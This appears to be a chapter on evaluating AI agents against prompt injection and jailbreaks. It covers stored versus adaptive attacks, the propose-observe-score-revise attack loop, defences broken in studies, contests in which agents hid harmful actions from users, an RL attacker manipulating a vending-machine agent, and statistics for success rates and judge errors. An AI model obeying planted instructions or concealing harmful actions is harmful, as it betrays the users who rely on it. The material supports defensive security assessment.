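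Another way to make a saturated test useful again is to remove the easy prompts. For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI took a public set of jailbreak prompts and removed those that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. The harder set separates models again, but its scores are not comparable with results on the full set. A customer who sees a vendor's score drop from one year to the next should first check whether the vendor changed the test.

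Saturation may mean that models have learned to resist planted instructions in general, or only the specific attacks on the list. Testing with new attacks helps distinguish the two. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the Gray Swan set with newer attacks, possibly because some of its resistance was specific to older ones, though the different test conditions could also explain the result.

The IPI benchmark may be approaching saturation too. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% would mean about two successes and Opus 4.8's 0.5% about six. The difference between the models would then depend on a few attacks, which is a good reason to report the rate over 15 attempts as well. On 1 September, less than six weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the benchmark.

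### Using a fixed set

A fixed set is most useful for comparing two versions of the same system. If the attacks, settings and number of runs stay the same, a large change in the score probably comes from the change in the system. For example, GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's filtered jailbreak prompts. By reading the failures, OpenAI traced some of the errors to the automated grader. The rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests for illicit help. The drop in score therefore overstated the regression, but OpenAI might have missed it without the old prompts.

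The vendor of the mail assistant can do the same on a smaller scale by storing every attack that has worked, including those from its penetration tests, and rerunning them after every change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this kind of regression testing for jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. The vendor should also rerun ordinary tasks, or it may mistake an increase in refusals of legitimate work for an improvement in security.

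Such a set loses its value if the developers tune the system to it. A vendor could add every attack in the set to a filter's blocklist and report an attack success rate of zero, although a reworded attack would still get through. To guard against this, testers can withhold some of the attacks from the developers and replace them from time to time. An assessor should ask who had access to the list, how old it is, and whether anyone has published it.

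A good score is much weaker evidence that the system would resist a real attacker. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may handle familiar patterns well but fail against new ones. Scores also go out of date quickly as developers release new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra.

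Stored attacks also can't adapt to what the model does, while a person who gets a refusal can try a different approach. VentureBeat reports that in independent tests of GPT-5.2 by the testing firm Promptfoo, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations.

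## Tests in which the attacker adapts

A stranger whose first message fails to make the mail assistant leak correspondence can reword it, try another pretext and keep whatever seemed to help. Adaptive tests give testers the same freedom. They take more work than replaying a stored list of attacks and are harder to repeat exactly, but defences that stop nearly every stored attack often fail adaptive tests.

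### The adaptive loop

Nasr and colleagues found one repeated loop behind most adaptive attacks on language models. A tester attacking the mail assistant would go through it like this:

1. Propose. The tester writes several hostile emails.
2. Observe. The assistant processes each one, and the tester records what it writes and which tools it calls.
3. Score. The tester rates how close each email came to the goal, such as getting an account number to an outside address. An email that made the assistant draft the forbidden message ranks above one that it merely summarised.
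4. Revise. The tester keeps the best emails, alters them and starts again.

The attack improves faster when the tester can observe more. With white-box access, the tester sees the model's internal calculations. With less access, they may see only the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, or only the final output. A real stranger usually sees only whether the stolen mail arrives, because the assistant's summary goes to the employee.

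Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know the design, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the design leaks. Nasr and colleagues wouldn't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could beat it in 24 hours. The result of an adaptive test therefore means little unless the report states what the testers could see, whether they knew how the defence worked and how many attempts they made.

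### Programs, experts and crowds

Of the three kinds of attacker that run this loop, the cheapest to run at scale is a program, which usually uses a second language model to write the attacks. In a search attack, the second model rewrites the most successful attacks so far. In reinforcement learning, the second model is trained with a reward for each attack that works.

Gradient-based programs are the standard tool for attacking image classifiers, and they fool those models far more reliably than people can. They do much worse against language models because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. One well-known gradient attack makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to tune a string of 20 tokens.

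Hired experts make far fewer attempts but understand what the application is for. They can notice, for example, that the mail assistant trusts calendar invitations more than messages. They are expensive, and their skill varies, so two firms may get different results on the same system.

The third kind is a public crowd, which organisers attract with a contest and prize money. A crowd produces varied ideas, but its effort is uneven because contestants choose their targets and a few skilled people often account for much of the success.

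### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in October 2025. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and checked the successes by hand because automated graders can be fooled.

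| How the defence works | Defence | What counted as success | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks out or repeats trusted text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Agent carries out the attacker's task | above 95% |
| Adds an optimised safety prompt | RPO | Model gives a harmful answer | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Model gives a harmful answer | 100% |
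| Trains the model on known attacks | StruQ | Model prints a phrase the attacker chose | every case tested |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Agent carries out the attacker's task | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Planted instruction gets past filter and model | above 90% |
| Filters text with a separate classifier | PIGuard | Planted instruction gets past filter and model | 71% |
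| Runs the model a second time and compares its tool calls | MELON | Agent makes the attacker's tool call | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, gives a model a secret to repeat and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. The attack got past this check every time and made the model do a different task from the one its user had set, about as accurately as an undefended model would have.

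The prompt-based defences show the largest change. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let as few as 1% of AgentDojo's stored attacks succeed, but a search program raised the success rate to more than 95% on the same benchmark. Both defences remind the model of what the user asked for, but an attacker can present the malicious step as a prerequisite for the user's task.

The percentages in the table aren't comparable, because making a model print a chosen word is much less serious than making an agent send private files, and each defence faced the benchmark its designers had used. The results show that each defence failed when attackers adapted to it, but not which defence is best.

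More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants as a group succeeded every time. A scenario counted as beaten if any of several hundred people beat it, so the result doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the program.

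None of the 12 defences uses ordinary program code to limit which tools an agent may use or where it may send data, so the study gives no reason to doubt a permission limit or an approval step. It does strongly undermine a vendor's claim that a prompt or filter works when the only evidence is a good score on stored attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless attackers, but warn that a filter strict enough to catch the subtler attacks would also block much ordinary text.

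### The gap on small models

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared stored and adaptive attacks on two small open models. They took the worst result for each defence under each kind of attack and averaged across the defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% under stored attacks and 41.8% under adaptive attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

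These figures probably overstate the gap. He and colleagues ran the stored attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they describe as a "vulnerable subset". If those 40 were already easier to attack, part of the rise comes from the choice of cases. A fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same cases.

He and colleagues also designed a defence that trains models to check each action against the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it no more than 10% of the time. This is better evidence than a score on stored attacks. But the same team chose the attacks, and outsiders have broken many image defences whose designers had run their own adaptive tests.

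### Defences that follow the data

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the same question more cautiously. It extends AgentDojo with an attacker that doesn't know which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask for. The attacker learns only how many times a planted text succeeded across several user requests. A language model looks at the best attempts so far, guesses why the others failed and writes a new one. The attacker gets six rounds.

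Even this attacker did much better than the stored attacks against some defences. On an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every stored attack but let 28.0% of the adapted ones through. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% of the adapted attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter, but their program also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The results for such a filter depend heavily on the attacker and the model, so a vendor that quotes a single figure without naming them has left out important information.

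Two of the ten defences, CaMeL and ROPE, held up better because they track where information comes from. In ROPE, an agent can use a value in a sensitive action only if the value traces back to the user. An assistant with this protection could not send mail to an address that appeared only in a stranger's email, however the attacker worded the message. The protection depends on the policy being written correctly. Ma and other members of the team also designed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be stronger evidence.

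Defences of this kind make agents less useful. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. ROPE lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points. DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan based on the user's request, cut the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. The filters PIGuard and Protect AI reduced task completion by a quarter to a half on every model.

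The wording of the user's request also mattered. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much each left to outside content. "Change my address to this one" leaves nothing to outside content, "pay the bill in this file" takes the amount and payee from the file, and "do everything on my to-do list" takes the actions themselves from the list. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the most open ones. When outside content determines the agent's actions, a planted instruction can look like another item on the list, so a filter for suspicious instructions has little to detect.

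An assessor should look at the tasks in a vendor's test. If every simulated employee gives the mail assistant precise instructions, the score will overstate the security of a product advertised as able to "deal with your inbox".

### An output filter that never failed

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks by a chatbot's user. The researchers put three secrets, such as a database code, into the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program acting as the user then tried to extract them with ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. The researchers ran it against nine configurations, from no protection to every defence combined.

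Only the two configurations with an output filter prevented all leaks. Deep and colleagues recorded none from them across six runs and 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary code that compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks the reply if they share text. Each of the other defences, used alone, eventually let attackers extract all or nearly all of the secrets.

The way they counted leaks weakens this result considerably. The scoring program looked for the exact text of the secrets, the chatbot's name or long phrases from the prompt, and the filter blocked replies by the same kind of exact match. If the chatbot had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both can miss such leaks. The 15,000 attacks mostly confirm that the filter matches strings reliably. A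 customer would need to see a test in which the scorer also detects encoded and paraphrased secrets.

Another of their results makes the filter look less essential. When they removed it from the combined configuration and ran 5,000 more attacks, 23 leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where a single secret is worth 0.3, so no attack leaked a complete secret in its original form.

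The study is more convincing on how long a test should last. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the defence that states the security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt had leaked only a fragment, which scored 0.05. It failed at round 277, with a score of 0.95. Another defence, which tells the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, lasted 247 rounds. In both cases the score stayed near zero for thousands of attacks and then jumped in a single round, so a tester who stopped after a week of failed attacks would have seen no warning.

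Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells security testing and recommends its own product in the paper. Its advice to keep secrets out of prompts is still sound. The filter would help the mail assistant less than the chatbot because it needs a list of forbidden text. A vendor can list its passwords but can't list everything in a mailbox that an outsider shouldn't read.

### Adaptive results for Claude Opus 5

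Anthropic published results from adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, along with results from stored attacks. The tests covered writing code, operating a computer through its screen and using a web browser.

The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. It made 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks and each scenario had ten attempts. Anthropic selected browser scenarios in which the model always saw the planted text, so that missing the text could not count as resisting it.

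The table gives the results with the model's extended thinking turned on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Type of work | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
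| Browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The first two rows have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the successes were spread very differently across scenarios. In the coding test, about 45 successful attempts were spread over 13 scenarios. In the computer use test, all 15 or so successes came in a single scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time.

For coding and computer use, the safeguard was a set of probes that inspect tool results and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser test, Anthropic turned on its strongest protection, auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack therefore has to get past two checks, one on tool results and one on tool calls.

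After the release, The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credited the model with the zero in the last row. Results for the other models in Anthropic's table suggest that auto mode deserves most of the credit. Claude Mythos 5 failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 81 failures to one. A vendor that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 can't cite the zero unless the agent has comparable protection, and the vendor should also show that this protection was tested against attackers who could revise their attacks.

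Adaptive testing also found differences between models that had scored similarly on stored attacks. The next table shows Anthropic's scores on stored attacks, from Gray Swan's benchmark, next to its adaptive results without safeguards.

| Model | Stored attacks, success within 15 attempts | Adaptive, coding | Adaptive, computer use | Adaptive, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
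| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 scored almost the same on the stored attacks, but in the browser test, attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded more than 30 times as often as attempts against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 came second on the stored attacks and was nearly as weak as Opus 4.8 in the browser. A buyer who chose a model for a browser agent by its stored-attack score could easily have picked the wrong one.

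In the coding test, Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios it was later scored on, but against earlier models, so it may have found fewer weaknesses in Opus 5 than an attacker trained on Opus 5 would have. A scenario also counts as broken if any of 200 attempts succeeds, which makes the number of broken scenarios noisy. For Mythos 5, the probes slightly lowered the share of attempts that succeeded, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

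### A public competition

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed the results of a public competition to attack AI agents. Gray Swan ran the three-week competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of these attempts succeeded.

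The contest had 41 scenarios, 37 of which count in the published rates. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read, so that the user misses it. Contestants saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they did not know which model they were attacking.

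In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judged the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it concealed what had happened. If an assistant hid the deadline but told the user about a strange instruction in the marketing email, the attack failed. The second check is realistic because users tend to read the final reply and skip the log of tool calls.

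Counting only the attacks in which the model also concealed the harmful action lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest published rate, at 8.5%, but it took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. It concealed about a quarter of its harmful actions, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. For a bank transfer, the rate of harmful actions is the one that matters, since the money is gone whether or not the user finds out.

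Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all tries, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. Both rates are valid, so a reader comparing two contests has to check which denominator each organiser used.

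Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.82% of attempts), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have resembled the material developers use in safety training, because they drew on real coding sessions. Contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

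Attempts were spread unevenly, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Still, most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates. The ranking of the models is therefore more believable than the exact percentages.

### Live bug bounties

A bug bounty pays people for each flaw they find in a current product. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long bounty in which expert red-teamers attacked a group of leading models in 11 new scenarios. The organizers hid the models' names. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so no one could inflate the count by repeating an attack that worked.

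Attacks on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.19% of attempts. The rate was 1.41% for the older Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% for the weakest model in the group. As in its comparison on stored attacks, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models in their normal configuration.

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied for first, but Sonnet 5 did better on coding, failing 0.1% of the time compared with 0.41% for Opus 4.8. In the tool-use scenarios, Sonnet 5 failed 0.35% of the time, while no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded.

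Results for Opus 4.8 show how much the attacker and the scenarios can affect the result. Human experts beat it in 0.41% of coding attempts during the bounty, and Shade beat it in 7.03%, about 17 times as often, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either number.

Bounties are useful because people who don't work for the vendor attack the current model, though the vendor may still choose the scenarios and rules. But bounties take time to organise, and developers now release models every few weeks. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 system card, the bounty for that model was still being set up. A bounty result in a newly released system card may therefore be for an older model.

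### GPT-Red and human testers

OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train attackers for some time. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker that looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a much stronger attacker, and the company used as much computing power on it as on some of its largest late-stage training runs.

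GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. It earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

To compare GPT-Red with human testers, OpenAI rebuilt the arena from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had analysed and had both attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers did so in 13%. Nine months earlier, people had beaten the search program in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

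The reversal may be real, but the two comparisons differ. Nasr and colleagues compared several hundred contestants with one program, on systems with added defences. GPT-Red had not seen the arena's scenarios in training, but it had trained against a wide range of models, which may have included GPT-5.1 or something close to it. An assessor would also want to know how many attempts each side made, because a program can make thousands where a person might make ten.

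Even with those reservations, the result gives a customer less reason to be reassured by a human test that found no way in. If people beat 13% of the scenarios and a program beats 84%, the people's failures on the rest were not evidence of a strong system. OpenAI does not let outside firms use GPT-Red, so a vendor that isn't one of the leading developers will have to rely on weaker tools.

### Whether real attackers could do this

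Anthropic notes that in its own adaptive tests, the automated attacker practised on the test scenarios themselves and got many attempts at each. A real attacker normally doesn't know how the target is set up, and every failed attempt adds to the risk of detection. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about their contestants, who knew the exact tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would first have to discover details such as the identifier of the email to hide. They therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a measure of how often attacks occur in the world.

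There is evidence that attackers succeed more often when they know more about the defence. The program that attacked MELON succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. The attacker in *AutoDojo* had little information and mostly failed against the better models. For instance, it succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with DRIFT installed.

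Finding an attack and using it are separate steps. An attacker may need hundreds of attempts to find a text that works, but can make them privately and then plant the result once. Anthropic also points out that one hostile text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against a vending machine in its office that an AI agent runs. GPT-Red first got a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could watch the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell at that price, and cancelled another customer's order. The copy closely matched the original, so GPT-Red had more help than most attackers would.

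Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. However, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore gains little by practising on a weak free model if the target runs on a strong one. But anyone can pay for access to the strong models, and attacks found against Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when the researchers reran them on the same model.

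The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether an outsider can get a copy of the product. If the mail assistant is on general sale, an attacker can buy a subscription, fill a mailbox with invented messages and practise for weeks without alerting the eventual victims. The vendor might notice unusual activity in that account, but only if it checks for it. For such a product, the relevant figure is the number of scenarios that an attacker can break with many attempts.

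If a bank builds its own agent and never sells it, an outsider has to guess what tools the agent has and test each guess on the real system, where it can leave a record. The success rate of a first attempt is then closer to the bank's actual exposure, provided that nobody who knows the system helps the attacker and someone at the bank reads the records.

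## What a measured success rate can support

A percentage from an attack test depends on what the testers counted, how many trials they ran and how they decided whether an attack had worked. An assessor can check much of this with simple arithmetic if the report gives the counts behind its percentages.

### Attempts and scenarios

In Anthropic's adaptive coding test, 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts on Claude Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

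The 0.56% is the average chance, across the scenarios, that a single attempt works. It is the relevant figure for the bank, because outsiders cannot practise on its agent. The 32.5% is the share of scenarios in which an attacker with 200 tries succeeds at least once, and it is the relevant figure for the mail assistant.

The scenario figure is also much less certain than the 8,000 attempts suggest. If the 40 scenarios are a random sample of similar coding work, 13 out of 40 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 48%. Repeating the test on the same 40 scenarios would hardly narrow that range, but testing more scenarios would.

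Published tests often don't make clear whether a success rate is based on one response per request or many. According to Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the usual attack success rate for jailbreaks is the share of harmful requests for which at least one response was judged a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The first method needed only one success in 392 responses per request, while the older one got a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary a lot. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks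 in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on its old Claude 2 model, which gave harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%). Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. That rate is closer to what users would experience, because they receive individual responses.

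### Repeated tries

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's fixed set, the same calculation predicted 38% over fifteen attempts, based on a 3.1% chance per attempt, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

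Differences in difficulty between scenarios can account for the gap. Suppose that 14.5% of attempts succeed in 6 of the benchmark's 28 scenarios and none succeed in the other 22. The average is still 3.1%. With fifteen attempts per scenario, the chance of at least one success is about 90% in each of the 6 weak scenarios and zero in the rest, so the overall rate is 6/28 × 0.90, or 19%. Whenever difficulty varies, putting the average rate into the formula overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts.

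Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how the chance of success is spread across requests. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). For a large number of tries N, the success rate is approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

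where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so the rate climbs slowly. In their jailbreak tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Setting α to about 0.15 and β to about 4.6 reproduces both of Sol's published figures. The table shows what each assumption predicts.

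| Assumption about the scenarios | 1 try | 15 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally difficult | 3.1% | 38% | 96% |
| 6 weak scenarios, 22 that never fail | 3.1% | 19% | 21% |
| Difficulty follows a Beta curve | 3.1% | 20% | 37% |
| Measured | 3.1% | 20.0% | not reported |

The second and third rows fit the measurements about equally well but disagree widely at 100 tries. Two published figures aren't enough to tell which is right, so an assessor who wants to know what 100 tries would achieve needs results by scenario or a longer test. Extrapolation also fails if the attacker learns from each refusal, because later attempts are then better than the first.

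Rankings can also change with the number of tries. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random alterations to a prompt succeeded less often than a more sophisticated attack with one try, but more often with fifteen. A vendor that compares two filters using a single try may therefore choose the one that is weaker against an attacker who keeps trying.

### No successes in 129 scenarios

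With auto mode on, nobody broke Opus 5 in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. That doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If a share p of all similar scenarios were breakable, a random sample of 129 would contain none of them with probability (1 − p)^129. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) = 2.3%

The test rules out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 2.3% in such scenarios. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives the same figure (3/129).

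A product that failed in 1% of scenarios would still have a 27% chance of passing all 129 (0.99^129), and one that failed in 0.1% would have an 88% chance. Kaur calculates that keeping the chance of a misleading clean result below 5% takes 299 independent trials if the true failure rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Clean results are therefore good evidence against common failures but not against rare ones.

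A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results. If no attack succeeded, every draw is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0% however few attacks were tried. A vendor who reports that interval as a measure of uncertainty is making a mistake. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), which tested agents with long histories, recorded no successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 and for that reason did not treat the resulting interval as informative.

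Anthropic's testers made ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 in all, and 3/1,290 would be 0.23%. But ten attempts at one scenario share the same task, the same tools and much of the same difficulty, so after the first few failures the rest add little. The standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a first approximation, divides the number of attempts by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if the results of attempts at the same scenario are no more alike than those of attempts at different scenarios, and 1 if attempts at the same scenario always have the same result. The 1,290 attempts are equivalent to 1,290 independent attempts if ρ is 0, and to 129 if ρ is 1.

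Anthropic's results without safeguards allow a rough estimate of ρ. About 48 attempts succeeded (3.70% of 1,290), all in 11 scenarios. ρ was between about 0.35 and 0.83, depending on how the successes were divided among those scenarios. That gives a design effect of about 4 to 8.5, so the 1,290 attempts are equivalent to roughly 150 to 310 independent ones, and the bound is 1% to 2%. The correlation might be different with auto mode on, and it can't be estimated from a test with no successes, so 2.3% is the safer figure to quote.

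NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes a system's performance on the fixed items in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar items. Extra attempts can give a more precise estimate of how the assistant does on these 129 scenarios. A customer's own tasks are new scenarios, and the uncertainty about how the assistant will do on them depends mainly on how many different scenarios the testers sampled.

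Kaur argues that an adaptive attack in which an expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, is one trial, and that an independent repeat means starting again with a different operator or random seed. The output filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks was tested in only six runs. With the run as the unit, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39% per run, instead of 0.02% per attack. The 39% bound is probably too pessimistic for a simple string filter, whose behaviour a developer can read in its code, but it would be fair for a model.

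A clean result is also weak evidence of safety unless the attacker could have beaten a weak system. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe products and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the product is safe are multiplied by nine (0.90/0.10). If it instead breaks 85% of safe products, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5 (0.15/0.10). Kaur therefore asks testers to measure their attack on a system known to be vulnerable. Anthropic's browser test included something close to this, because the testers broke Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios with the safeguards off.

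### Errors by the automated judge

When success means a transfer to the attacker's account, ordinary code can check it. When it depends on what a reply means, for instance whether a chatbot gave useful help with a crime, testers usually ask a second model to judge. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes it recognises, and its specificity is the share of failures it correctly labels as failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a formula from medical screening:

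true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge reports that 3% of attacks succeeded, and that its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity 98%. The true rate is

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.93 = 1.1%

The correction is so large because two-thirds of the 300 reported successes were false. Of 10,000 attacks, about 108 actually succeeded, and the judge caught 102 of them. It also wrongly flagged 2% of the 9,892 failures as successes, which added 198. Judges tend to overstate low success rates because there are so many failures to mislabel. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true rate below about 29% and understates any rate above it.

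The correction depends on knowing the judge's error rates. If the specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be zero, and at 99% it would be 2.1%. Testers estimate these error rates by having people label a sample of replies. If they checked the judge on 200 known successes and 200 known failures, Lee and colleagues' interval for the example would run from zero to about 2.8%, even with 10,000 attacks. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 known failures, so labelling more of those would narrow the interval far more than running more attacks.

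The correction helps little when the judge is inaccurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

Repeated tries make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and testers count a request as broken when any of 50 replies gets a flag, a safe model appears to fail on about 64% of requests (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, which they may not be. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an attack that works by trying many versions and had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers allowed for false positives.

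The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small models. A judge that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%). A language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4 of the same 150 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

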